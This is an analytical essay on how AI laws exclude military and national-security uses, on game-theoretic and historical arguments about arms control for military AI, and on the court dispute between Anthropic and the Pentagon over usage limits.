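| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Activities protecting national security | The state's view of its interests, within international law |
| South Korea's AI law, Article 4(2) | AI only for defence or national security | Purpose, as specified by decree |

Suppose an army uses AI to rank applicants for civilian jobs in its canteens. An exclusion based on the user would exempt the software because the army runs it. An exclusion based on purpose might not, since hiring a cook is an ordinary employment decision. But an exclusion based on purpose would cover a private contractor that analyses battlefield intelligence for the army, even though the contractor is not part of the armed forces.

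An exclusion for national security is harder to limit, because governments decide what threatens them. The EU's highest court tried to set limits in 2020, in a case about data that telecom companies keep for the security services. It defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. It also held that the exception from EU law covers only what governments do themselves, not duties they impose on private companies.

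Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with that ruling by also exempting private bodies. If the court agreed, it could narrow the exclusion. The argument is more promising for intelligence work than for weapons, because the ruling concerned national security surveillance and not armies.

### Three cases under the EU Act

The AI Act does not apply to a system built only for defence, even if a private company builds it. For example, it does not cover software that finds tanks in satellite images if a defence ministry pays a contractor to build it and only the army receives it.

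The answer is less certain if the contractor builds a general-purpose model and sells it only to armies. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the exclusion for scientific research covers both systems and models. On a literal reading, the duties might therefore apply even to this contractor. Governments would argue that Article 2(3) also preserves their powers over national security. They would probably win, since regulating a model made only for armies would defeat much of the exclusion's purpose.

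Suppose a company sells a language model to businesses across Europe, and an army later buys it to summarise intelligence reports. Under Recital 24, part of the explanatory introduction to the EU AI Act, the Act does not cover the army's use, whether or not the model has been modified. The company must still meet the Act's requirements for the product it sells to civilians.

The army would not have to supervise the system or keep records as the Act requires some civilian users to do. It could also ask for a version that no longer refuses to suggest targets, and that version would be exempt as long as its purpose was exclusively military.

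The Act does not require companies to build separate versions of their systems for civilian and national security customers, although the Verfassungsblog article claims that companies supplying both will need at least two. Under recital 24, a system sold for both purposes has to comply, but armed forces remain free to use it. A company could therefore sell the same compliant product to both, though an army might want something different.

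**The AI Act applies to a military system once the police start using it.** If an army lends the police a drone with face recognition and they fly it over a demonstration, recital 24 makes the police responsible for compliance unless the system already complies. Even brief civilian use is enough, according to Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*.

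Article 5 bans the police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Many other police uses of AI count as high-risk. Article 10 requires the developers of high-risk systems to examine where their training data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. A police force that inherits a military system may be unable to trace this, because the data may be classified. The rules for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, and police forces will have exemptions. For example, Article 49(4) puts their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

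The police could also claim to be protecting national security, which would take the drone back outside the Act. EU case law distinguishes a serious and present or foreseeable threat to the state from the general risk of crime and disorder. Verfassungsblog points out that a developer can hardly apply this distinction when it first sells a system. A police search of a crowd for a suspected terrorist might fall into either category, depending on how serious and immediate the threat is.

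Much of this depends on recital 24, which guides courts but, unlike an article, does not bind them. But Article 2(3) supports similar answers, because it excludes a system only "in so far" as its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security.

### Why governments want these exclusions

Recital 24 gives several reasons for the EU's exclusion. One is sovereignty, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. Another is that armies already have their own law, and the recital calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. It also cites the "operational needs" of national security work, which include secrecy.

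Secrecy is a better reason to limit who inspects a system than to have no inspection. Under Article 78(3) of the AI Act, the technical documents for sensitive police systems stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them. Governments could design a similar procedure for armies, but the risk would be larger, because a rival that learned how a weapon's software works might be able to defeat it.

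Critics reply that the exclusions leave a gap in regulation where mistakes can kill the most people. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) calls the lack of a global framework for military AI a "regulatory void". She rejects the argument that security concerns make military AI a purely national matter. Its effects cross borders, she argues, and EU states already cooperate on defence through bodies such as the European Defence Fund.

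The European Defence Fund's existence proves little by itself, because paying for weapons together is much easier than letting an outsider regulate them. Its rules are better evidence. Article 10(6) of its founding regulation bars it from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people, though it can still fund defensive countermeasures. EU states have therefore accepted a common rule on some military AI for projects the EU funds, but a government can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

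Verfassungsblog describes fears that authorities will use the national security exclusion for non-military work such as border management, where AI can seriously harm people who pose no threat. The separate defence exclusion raises this problem less, because checking passports would be hard to describe as military work.

Some defence experts worry instead that the exclusions protect the military too little. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* calls them "porous" for dual-use technology and warns armed forces not to rely on them, because civilian rules can still affect what suppliers offer and what it costs.

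### The law that still applies to armies

Excluding an army from one law does not exempt it from the rest. For example, ICAO's study notes that the 1949 Geneva Conventions protect medical aircraft and some civilian crew members under their own rules, whatever status the Chicago Convention gives the aircraft.

Humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, binds an army whether a person or an AI program picks the target. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander cannot avoid these duties by saying that the software recommended the strike.

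Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also requires parties to the protocol to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an AI system that selects targets, reviewers might ask how often it mistakes civilians for soldiers and whether an operator has enough time to stop it. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

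Weapons reviews are the nearest thing in the law of war to the safety assessments in civilian AI law, but they are a much weaker check on governments. Each state reviews its own weapons, does not have to publish the results, and does not need approval from any foreign body. Few states are publicly known to have a formal review procedure. Article 36 also may not cover some military AI. Software that schedules fuel deliveries is probably not a weapon, means or method of warfare, and it is open to argument whether software that ranks possible targets for a human commander is one. A developer can also retrain a model after the review, so a favourable result may no longer describe the system in use.

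Humanitarian law applies mainly during armed conflict, but human rights law also applies in peacetime. Verfassungsblog notes that the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, so a European government can be liable if its security services use AI to violate someone's rights. EU data protection law can also apply, for example when the security services use personal data that an internet provider first collected.

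Governments have also adopted their own rules. According to the Atlantic Council, a 2024 US framework prohibited some uses of AI in national security, including in the chain of decisions that leads to firing a nuclear weapon. Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I* describes Singapore's principles, which require military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe throughout its development and use. Such rules can be more specific than humanitarian law, and a defence ministry may take them seriously. But a government can revise its own policy without asking other states, and rivals have little way of knowing whether its armed forces follow it.

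## Why is military AI argued to be out of reach of market access rules?

Governments wrote armed forces out of their AI laws, and they could write them back in. Whether market access rules would then have any hold over an army is a separate question, and the IAIO proposal does not settle it. Trager and colleagues give three reasons for regulating civilian AI first:

- Private companies lead AI development, whereas nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes.
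- Civilian rules looked feasible in 2023, when all the leading AI states were already discussing regulation at home.
- Arms control is slow, difficult and often unsuccessful, and civilian rules should not have to wait for it.

These are reasons for regulating civilian AI before military AI. In a footnote, the researchers say that regulating military AI is also urgent and that governments should pursue it in parallel. They consider an agency covering both civilian and military AI a desirable goal.

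The reasons may also stop being true. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that governments may try to overtake companies once they notice how far behind they are. It is easier to confirm that arms control is slow. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiated several of the main Cold War treaties, has not produced a treaty for more than a quarter of a century.

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim. They think market access rules hold great promise for civilian AI but would not stop military races, any more than such rules could govern nuclear arms. The full case for this draws on several other works and rests on five claims:

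1. An army has little market to lose, because the state is buyer, user and regulator at once.
2. The prize is power over a rival, so cheating pays more than it does in commerce.
3. No outside authority can punish a great power.
4. Inspection can expose the secrets that keep a country safe.
5. States that are behind may have the most reason to cut safety.

### What an army has to lose

A defence ministry pays for AI out of taxes, uses it itself and writes the rules for it. If other countries refused to buy its targeting software, it would keep using the software at home.

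Sullivan argues that the usual checks on new technology are weak or absent in armed forces. The Pentagon gave large contracts to four AI companies instead of choosing between them, and it can afford for some of them to fail. Under its AI strategy, officials are to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Lawsuits are also a weaker check, because the US government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence about a classified system out of court. Sullivan also describes a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign manufacturers test weapons at the front, where failures could harm soldiers and civilians. Ukraine has reason to accept that risk because it is fighting an invasion, but no civilian regulator would allow it.

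However, armies depend on foreign suppliers. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera systems that Turkey was fitting to its Bayraktar drones, and it cancelled the permits in April 2021 after concluding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in Nagorno-Karabakh. The ban hurt Turkey, but it also gave Turkey a reason to end its dependence on Canada, and it switched to a camera made by a Turkish company.

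Other governments can also close their markets to a country's civilian economy in response to what its army does, as they do with economic sanctions. Under the IAIO proposal, the trade penalty for military AI would be close to zero because the IAIO would judge only civilian rules. Governments could design a harsher scheme, so it matters how large the penalty would have to be to be effective.

### The two-state example with armies

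In the civilian example, a state gained 2 by having lax rules while the other state's were strict, and exclusion reduced its payoff by 4. Now suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint, which means fully testing their military AI and not using the riskiest systems. The payoffs are again invented, with A's listed first.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
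| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 0, 18 |
| **A races** | 18, 0 | 6, 6 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 18 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 6 instead of 0. The gain of 8 from racing alone is four times the gain in the civilian example, because the state gets an advantage over its rival rather than just a few more AI companies. A state that shows restraint alone gets 0 because its rival can now threaten it.

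If exclusion costs an army nothing, even certain detection will not deter it. The civilian penalty of 4 would not be enough either. A penalty works only if

chance of detection × penalty > 8.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, civilian example | Penalty must exceed, military example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 25% | 8 | 32 |
| 10% | 20 | 80 |

If the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 16 to deter a state from cheating, which is more than the 10 it gets when both sides show restraint. A penalty of 20 would deter cheating if the chance of detection were above 40 per cent.

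Each state would also need more trust in the other. With certain detection and a penalty of 16, twice the gain from cheating, A should show restraint only if it thinks B is more than about 43 per cent likely to do the same. In the civilian example, where the penalty was also twice the gain, the threshold was only one third.

Cheating has to be detected early enough for other states to stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that designers of such an agreement must ask how long it would take to discover cheating, how long the cheating state would need to build the forbidden capability, and whether other states could stop it in time. If inspectors caught 80 per cent of cheating states, but only half of those before they had a usable advantage, the figure in the formula would be 40 per cent.

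How much a state gains by racing depends on the technology. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a formal model to show that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Software that could find a rival's nuclear submarines might decide a war, while better software for scheduling fuel deliveries would help an army but probably not decide one.

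The gain can also shrink over time. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, an extra warhead was worth relatively little. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this allowed the two countries to agree on limits to deployed warheads. Nobody knows whether the gains from military AI will level off in a similar way.

### Punishment without an outside authority

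No court or agency can impose a penalty of 8 on the United States, China or Russia, let alone 16. Great powers can also leave agreements that no longer suit them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, which expired three years later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three treaties between Russia and the West that had already collapsed, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

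The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that even the victims of cheating seldom respond. In its view, Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. The withdrawal was still a response, and it freed the United States to build the same kind of missile.

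States can therefore punish each other without an outside authority, by ending their own restraint. Suppose the military game repeats every year and a state that cheats once faces a racing rival from then on. Cheating brings an extra 8 in the first year and costs 4 in every later year, because the state gets 6 instead of 10. If a government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, restraint pays when

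4*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 8,

which means that *d* must be at least 2/3. If the rival takes two years to notice, *d* must be at least 0.82. A government that is worried about surviving the next election, or the next war, may not be that patient.

This kind of punishment has worked. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States said it would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

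A half-built radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single breach involving very powerful AI might leave the victim unable to retaliate. The state that cheated would then never face the years of lower payoffs that are meant to deter cheating in the repeated game. The threat of a renewed race therefore deters gradual cheating better than it deters a sudden breakthrough.

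### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are wasteful. If two rivals each build a thousand missiles, neither may be stronger than if both had built a hundred, and they could have spent the money on something else. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals so seldom agree to build fewer weapons.

The argument is that arms control agreements are hard to monitor, because each side must see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but a state that reveals too much becomes easier to attack. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which introduces a seminar by Vaynman, explains that information gathered to check compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

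A rough scale of inspection, from 0 (inspectors see nothing) to 10 (they see everything), shows how this can rule out a deal. If the rival needs at least 4 to feel confident and the inspected state can safely tolerate up to 6, they can agree on any level from 4 to 6. If the rival needs 8 and the state can tolerate only 3, no level works, even though both would be better off without the race.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the competition among great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. They calculate that these contests account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries. Iraq is an especially clear example because its government feared that UN weapons inspectors would help the United States find and attack its leaders, and in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections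 to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Coe and Vaynman's main model lets only one side arm, but an online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both can.

AI software means that inspectors need to see more and that states can safely reveal less. *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (Rosen, 2024) points out that a weapon can look the same from outside whether or not AI is controlling it, and that many weapons can switch between the two. An army could also show inspectors software that waits for human approval, then install a different version the next day. But giving inspectors more access is risky for the state, because a rival that obtained a targeting model could copy it or work out how to deceive it.

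In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how the chances of an arms control agreement depend on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see more if the uses look alike, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is everywhere. General-purpose AI raises both problems because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

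Data centres are easier to monitor than the software they run, because satellite images show the buildings but not what a model can do. The 1972 treaty on missile defence barred each side from deliberately hiding its forces from the other's satellites, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a similar rule could keep large data centres visible. Such a rule would help verify a limit on computing power, but satellites still would not show what an army does with a model it already has.

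Besides monitoring, another obstacle is unwillingness to make a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that good verification is of little use until both sides are open to a deal in principle. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by the New Books Network, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible. Occasional agreements are compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which explains why arms control is rare.

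### Do states that are behind take more risks?

Trager and colleagues write that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. They base this on a working paper whose results are more complicated.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, or it can choose a version of the technology to use now. A more capable version improves its chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up or take the lead.

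A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, so it waits. A state that is only moderately hostile to the leader also waits, because it would not gain enough from winning to risk a disaster. But a state that is fairly close behind and very hostile may gamble on a dangerous version of the technology. If it catches up, the risk of disaster falls, because it can then compete without gambling. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might.

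Making the technology safer can also raise the total risk in the model. If a version becomes less likely to cause a disaster, a state that would have chosen a weaker one may switch to it. This happens mainly when the rivals are not very hostile. Very hostile rivals are already inclined to use dangerous versions, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results depend on strong assumptions: there are only two states, the winner gets a decisive advantage, and a disaster hurts both. The model is more relevant to a race for a system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces than to an army's use of AI to sort satellite images, which doesn't fit these assumptions.

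It also suggests that export controls could either lower or raise the risk of disaster. If losing access to chips pushed a hostile rival so far back that it gave up, the risk would fall. If the rival had been level with the leader and dropped only slightly behind, it might start to gamble. A government deciding whether to cut off a rival's chips would find it very hard to predict which would happen.

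A leader could instead reward a rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

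### Have major powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They discuss the treaties on biological weapons, outer space and missile defence. They list the chemical weapons treaty and the 1922 naval treaty among the agreements but do not use them in the argument.

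| Treaty | What major powers gave up | How they checked | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships above agreed totals and sizes | No formal system | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No formal system | Nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | Satellites | The threat of retaliation |
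| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | On-site inspections | Conventional and nuclear weapons |

The biological weapons treaty fits the claim well. These weapons could harm the side that used them, and British analysts thought they would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret programme. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) still thinks the treaty probably did some good, because hardly any state now admits to having such weapons and scientists could not admit to working on them. He accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without it.

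The chemical weapons treaty is stronger evidence against Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that their list contains no precedent for verified limits that constrain major powers. The same list describes the treaty as having an "intrusive verification regime", and major powers did accept foreign inspectors at military sites. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000. Inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock in 2017 and that the United States had done so in 2023. The treaty has not ended chemical weapons, since Britain and its allies blamed Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

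The narrower claim about substitutes still holds in this case. Trager says the chemical and biological treaties were easier to agree because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. He adds that only the chemical treaty has a monitoring system, because armies saw chemical weapons as more useful on the battlefield than biological ones. Major powers will apparently accept inspections to give up a weapon that still has some military value, as long as they can manage without it.

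The chemical weapons treaty also uses market access, barring members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty in 1997, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it as much as $600 million a year in sales. A civilian industry's fear of losing markets helped bring a great power into an arms control treaty. However, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so joining required little military sacrifice. The trade penalty might have achieved nothing if the army had thought it needed the weapons.

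The treaty on missile defence went further than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. It limited deployment, as they say, but Article V also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty lasted thirty years. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more convincing when they say that missile defences did not work well enough at the time to change the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable.

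*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the missile defence treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage together. A great power may accept limits partly because it expects them to hurt its rival more. A treaty on military AI might need to let each side believe that the limits would hurt the other more.

The Washington Naval Treaty is the hardest case for the claim. Battleships were among the most powerful weapons of their time, and Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped some, cancelled others and accepted limits on the size and guns of new ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that navies then competed in cruisers and submarines, and that Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s. But if a submarine counts as a ready substitute for a battleship, almost every weapon has a substitute, and it is hard to imagine a treaty that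 would disprove the claim.

The history is still a good reason to doubt that major powers would give up advanced military AI altogether, but it is weaker evidence about particular uses. An army has no substitute for AI in general, but officers and politicians can keep deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons instead of handing that decision to an AI system. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that "intelligent" technology is unprecedented, so unprecedented agreements might follow.

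### Do armies have their own reasons to accept standards?

**Armies want reliable weapons.** During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three allied airmen. Armies have strong reason to prevent such accidents even if no foreign certifier requires them to.

But commanders also want speed, and they may accept a greater risk of accidents to get it. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first, even though he knew this made an unauthorised launch more likely. Armies also have less reason to prevent mistakes that mainly harm foreign civilians. A system that is extremely reliable for its owner can still frighten a rival into racing. And if armies improve safety because they want better weapons, the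 improvement doesn't come from market access rules.

The best case for applying market access rules directly to military products is that arms exporters have foreign sales to lose. A company that sells AI-guided drones to twenty countries would probably provide independent tests or a reliable way to call off an attack if enough of those buyers insisted.

Arms companies already make export models that differ from the ones used at home, so a manufacturer's own army could still order a different version. Buyers may also care more about price and performance than safety, particularly if they are at war. The United States buys so much from its own arms companies that foreign customers have limited influence over what those companies build for it.

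**Allies require common standards from one another.** NATO members agree on standards for ammunition, fuel, communications and other things so that their forces can fight together. They could do the same for AI, and an ally that refused might have its systems cut off from shared networks.

Allies can also exclude one another from military technology. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system that Washington thought could collect information about the plane. Turkey lost access to the fighter and its companies lost valuable work on it, but the government kept the Russian system. If a threat that large did not work on an ally, a threat of exclusion over AI testing standards might not either.

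The alliance's common standards would not bind the countries it is preparing to fight. Rosen notes that by August 2024 more than 50 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but that China, Russia and Israel had not. Common standards might even speed up the race by helping the alliance's forces work better together.

### Which claims survive?

The claim that an army has little market to lose is true of great powers but not of countries that import chips, models or weapons. Concern about relative power makes cheating more tempting when a small technical lead could decide a war, but a small lead in most logistics software would not. Inspection is a serious problem for software, though less so for large data centres. Great powers have no outside authority that could punish them, but rivals can still punish each other by racing. The claim about states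 that are behind applies only to those close enough to win and hostile enough to risk a disaster.

Only the claims about markets and outside punishment apply specifically to market access rules. The temptation to cheat and the danger of inspection would obstruct any agreement on military AI, including an arms control treaty adopted in place of an IAIO.

A market access scheme that covered military conduct could have some effect on a medium-sized country that buys its AI abroad. It would have far less effect on the United States and China, which have large home markets and can build much of their military AI themselves. The chemical weapons treaty suggests that a trade penalty could still help persuade a great power to give up something its armed forces hardly need.

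## How do civilian rules and military competition affect each other?

Civilian rules can reach armed forces through the companies that supply them. Military rivalry can also change which rules a government is willing to impose on those companies.

Civilian rules could influence military AI in four ways. Armies buy commercial models and chips, borrow civilian standards when they write contracts, and must deal with the conditions that developers attach to their products. They may also one day face inspection methods that engineers first tried in civilian data centres.

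### Commercial models and chips

Suppose a civilian law makes developers train their models to admit when they are unsure. If an army buys the same model that banks use, its intelligence analysts get the same behaviour, even if the defence ministry dislikes the law. This works only if the developer builds the safety into the model itself and not just into filters around it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives undisputed details of the protections in two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version has three layers: its training, safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful use, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has weaker forms of at least two of these. Its monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and its usage policy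 forbids less. A company can easily change filters and policies for one customer, but retraining a model takes more work, so behaviour that comes from training is more likely to remain in the version an army uses.

Civilian rules may not influence military models for long. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Militaries can ask for changes too. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, US officials described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Civilian rules will shape the Pentagon's models less as it tunes them further.

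The Pentagon's hurry to adopt new models could make civilian rules matter more to the military. Ariga (2026) explains in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy directs officials to field frontier models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for separate military testing, so the military would rely more on the developer's pre-release testing. A civilian law that improved this testing would quickly benefit the military, but one that delayed a release by six months would also delay military use, which gives a defence ministry a reason to oppose it.

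Armies also use commercial chips, so a civilian rule requiring every advanced chip to report large training runs would apply to military data centres unless governments allowed special chips for them. Defence ministries would almost certainly ask for an exemption, because a chip that reports to outsiders could reveal secret work. This part of the argument is still speculative, since no such requirement exists.

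### Civilian standards in military contracts

Writing a separate military standard is slow and expensive, so armed forces sometimes adopt a civilian one. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to use commercial specifications in their purchasing where they could and to justify any use of purely military ones. The US Air Force later required Boeing to get FAA certificates for the KC-46 tanker, developed from the 767 airliner, and then added its own military certification.

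This is a good precedent because the Air Force chose to involve a civilian regulator. It worked because much of the plane was an airliner, which the FAA already knew how to assess. A civilian standard for language models might similarly help an army that wants software to summarise documents. It would be much less useful for assessing how often a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

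Military buyers of AI have relied partly on a cloud security standard that civilian agencies also use. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, together with approval for two of the Pentagon's own security levels. But FedRAMP covers data protection, so a model can meet the standard and still give terrible advice.

Ariga proposes going further through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Its members could agree on requirements for testing, auditing and incident reports, and let only military suppliers that meet them compete for contracts or use shared computing power. Countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have bargaining power because the United States needs their equipment and expertise, but they also need the United States for their defence.

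American policy has moved in the opposite direction. Ariga describes a "wartime approach" in the Pentagon's strategy that puts speed ahead of certification and risk management. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Military procurement can spread safety standards among companies or pressure them to drop their own.

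### Inspection methods

Civilian systems are a safer place to develop verification methods, because inspectors can make mistakes in a bank's data centre without exposing war plans. To transfer to military systems, a method has to give inspectors the answer they need without revealing much else.

Nuclear inspectors have tried to extend civilian methods to military material. The International Atomic Energy Agency had long measured civilian plutonium by the radiation it gives off, and from 1996 to 2002 it worked with the United States and Russia on adapting such measurements to plutonium from weapons. Detailed readings could have revealed how the weapons were designed, so engineers put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector, who would see only a light showing whether the container passed the test. The political obstacles proved harder to overcome than the technical ones.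 Although the prototypes looked promising, the governments never put the system into use.

An equivalent for AI might show only whether a data centre had exceeded an agreed amount of training. Software can already detect training in data centres that cooperate, but a military operator would have a much stronger reason to disguise it than most companies would.

Testing finished models is more advanced. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before military use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests help the Pentagon decide whether to use the model, but a rival government would learn nothing from them. There is still no public example of one state using methods from civilian AI to verify another state's military AI.

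### Terms of use

A developer can also sell a model on the condition that the customer does not use it for certain purposes. The condition is reliable only if the developer can detect a breach and respond. It also helps if no equally good supplier offers easier terms.

Meta could not enforce its licence terms for Llama once people had downloaded the model, because it could not take the copies back. The licence prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, had used an early version to build a tool for military intelligence. Days later, Meta made Llama available to US defence agencies.

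After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. The project continued with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise, and two of its executives cited the global competition for AI leadership.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented test of a supplier's terms because both sides had to explain themselves in court.

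By January 2026, Anthropic allowed Pentagon users to do several things it prohibits for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as dangerous. After an 18-month review, it cleared Anthropic for top secret work while they were in force.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth told him on 24 February 2026 that other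 suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The judge in California later pointed out that declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk meant treating it as a danger, while using the Act meant treating it as essential to national security.

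#### What the government did

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about their draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

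Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for appeal. In late March, the court in California suspended the measures challenged there, and on 27 August it ruled against the government. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, which it upheld on 25 September.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
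| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on supplies for sensitive defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the government had no good reason to expect sabotage | Yes, through training and updates |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

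The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but it could not try to cripple Anthropic.

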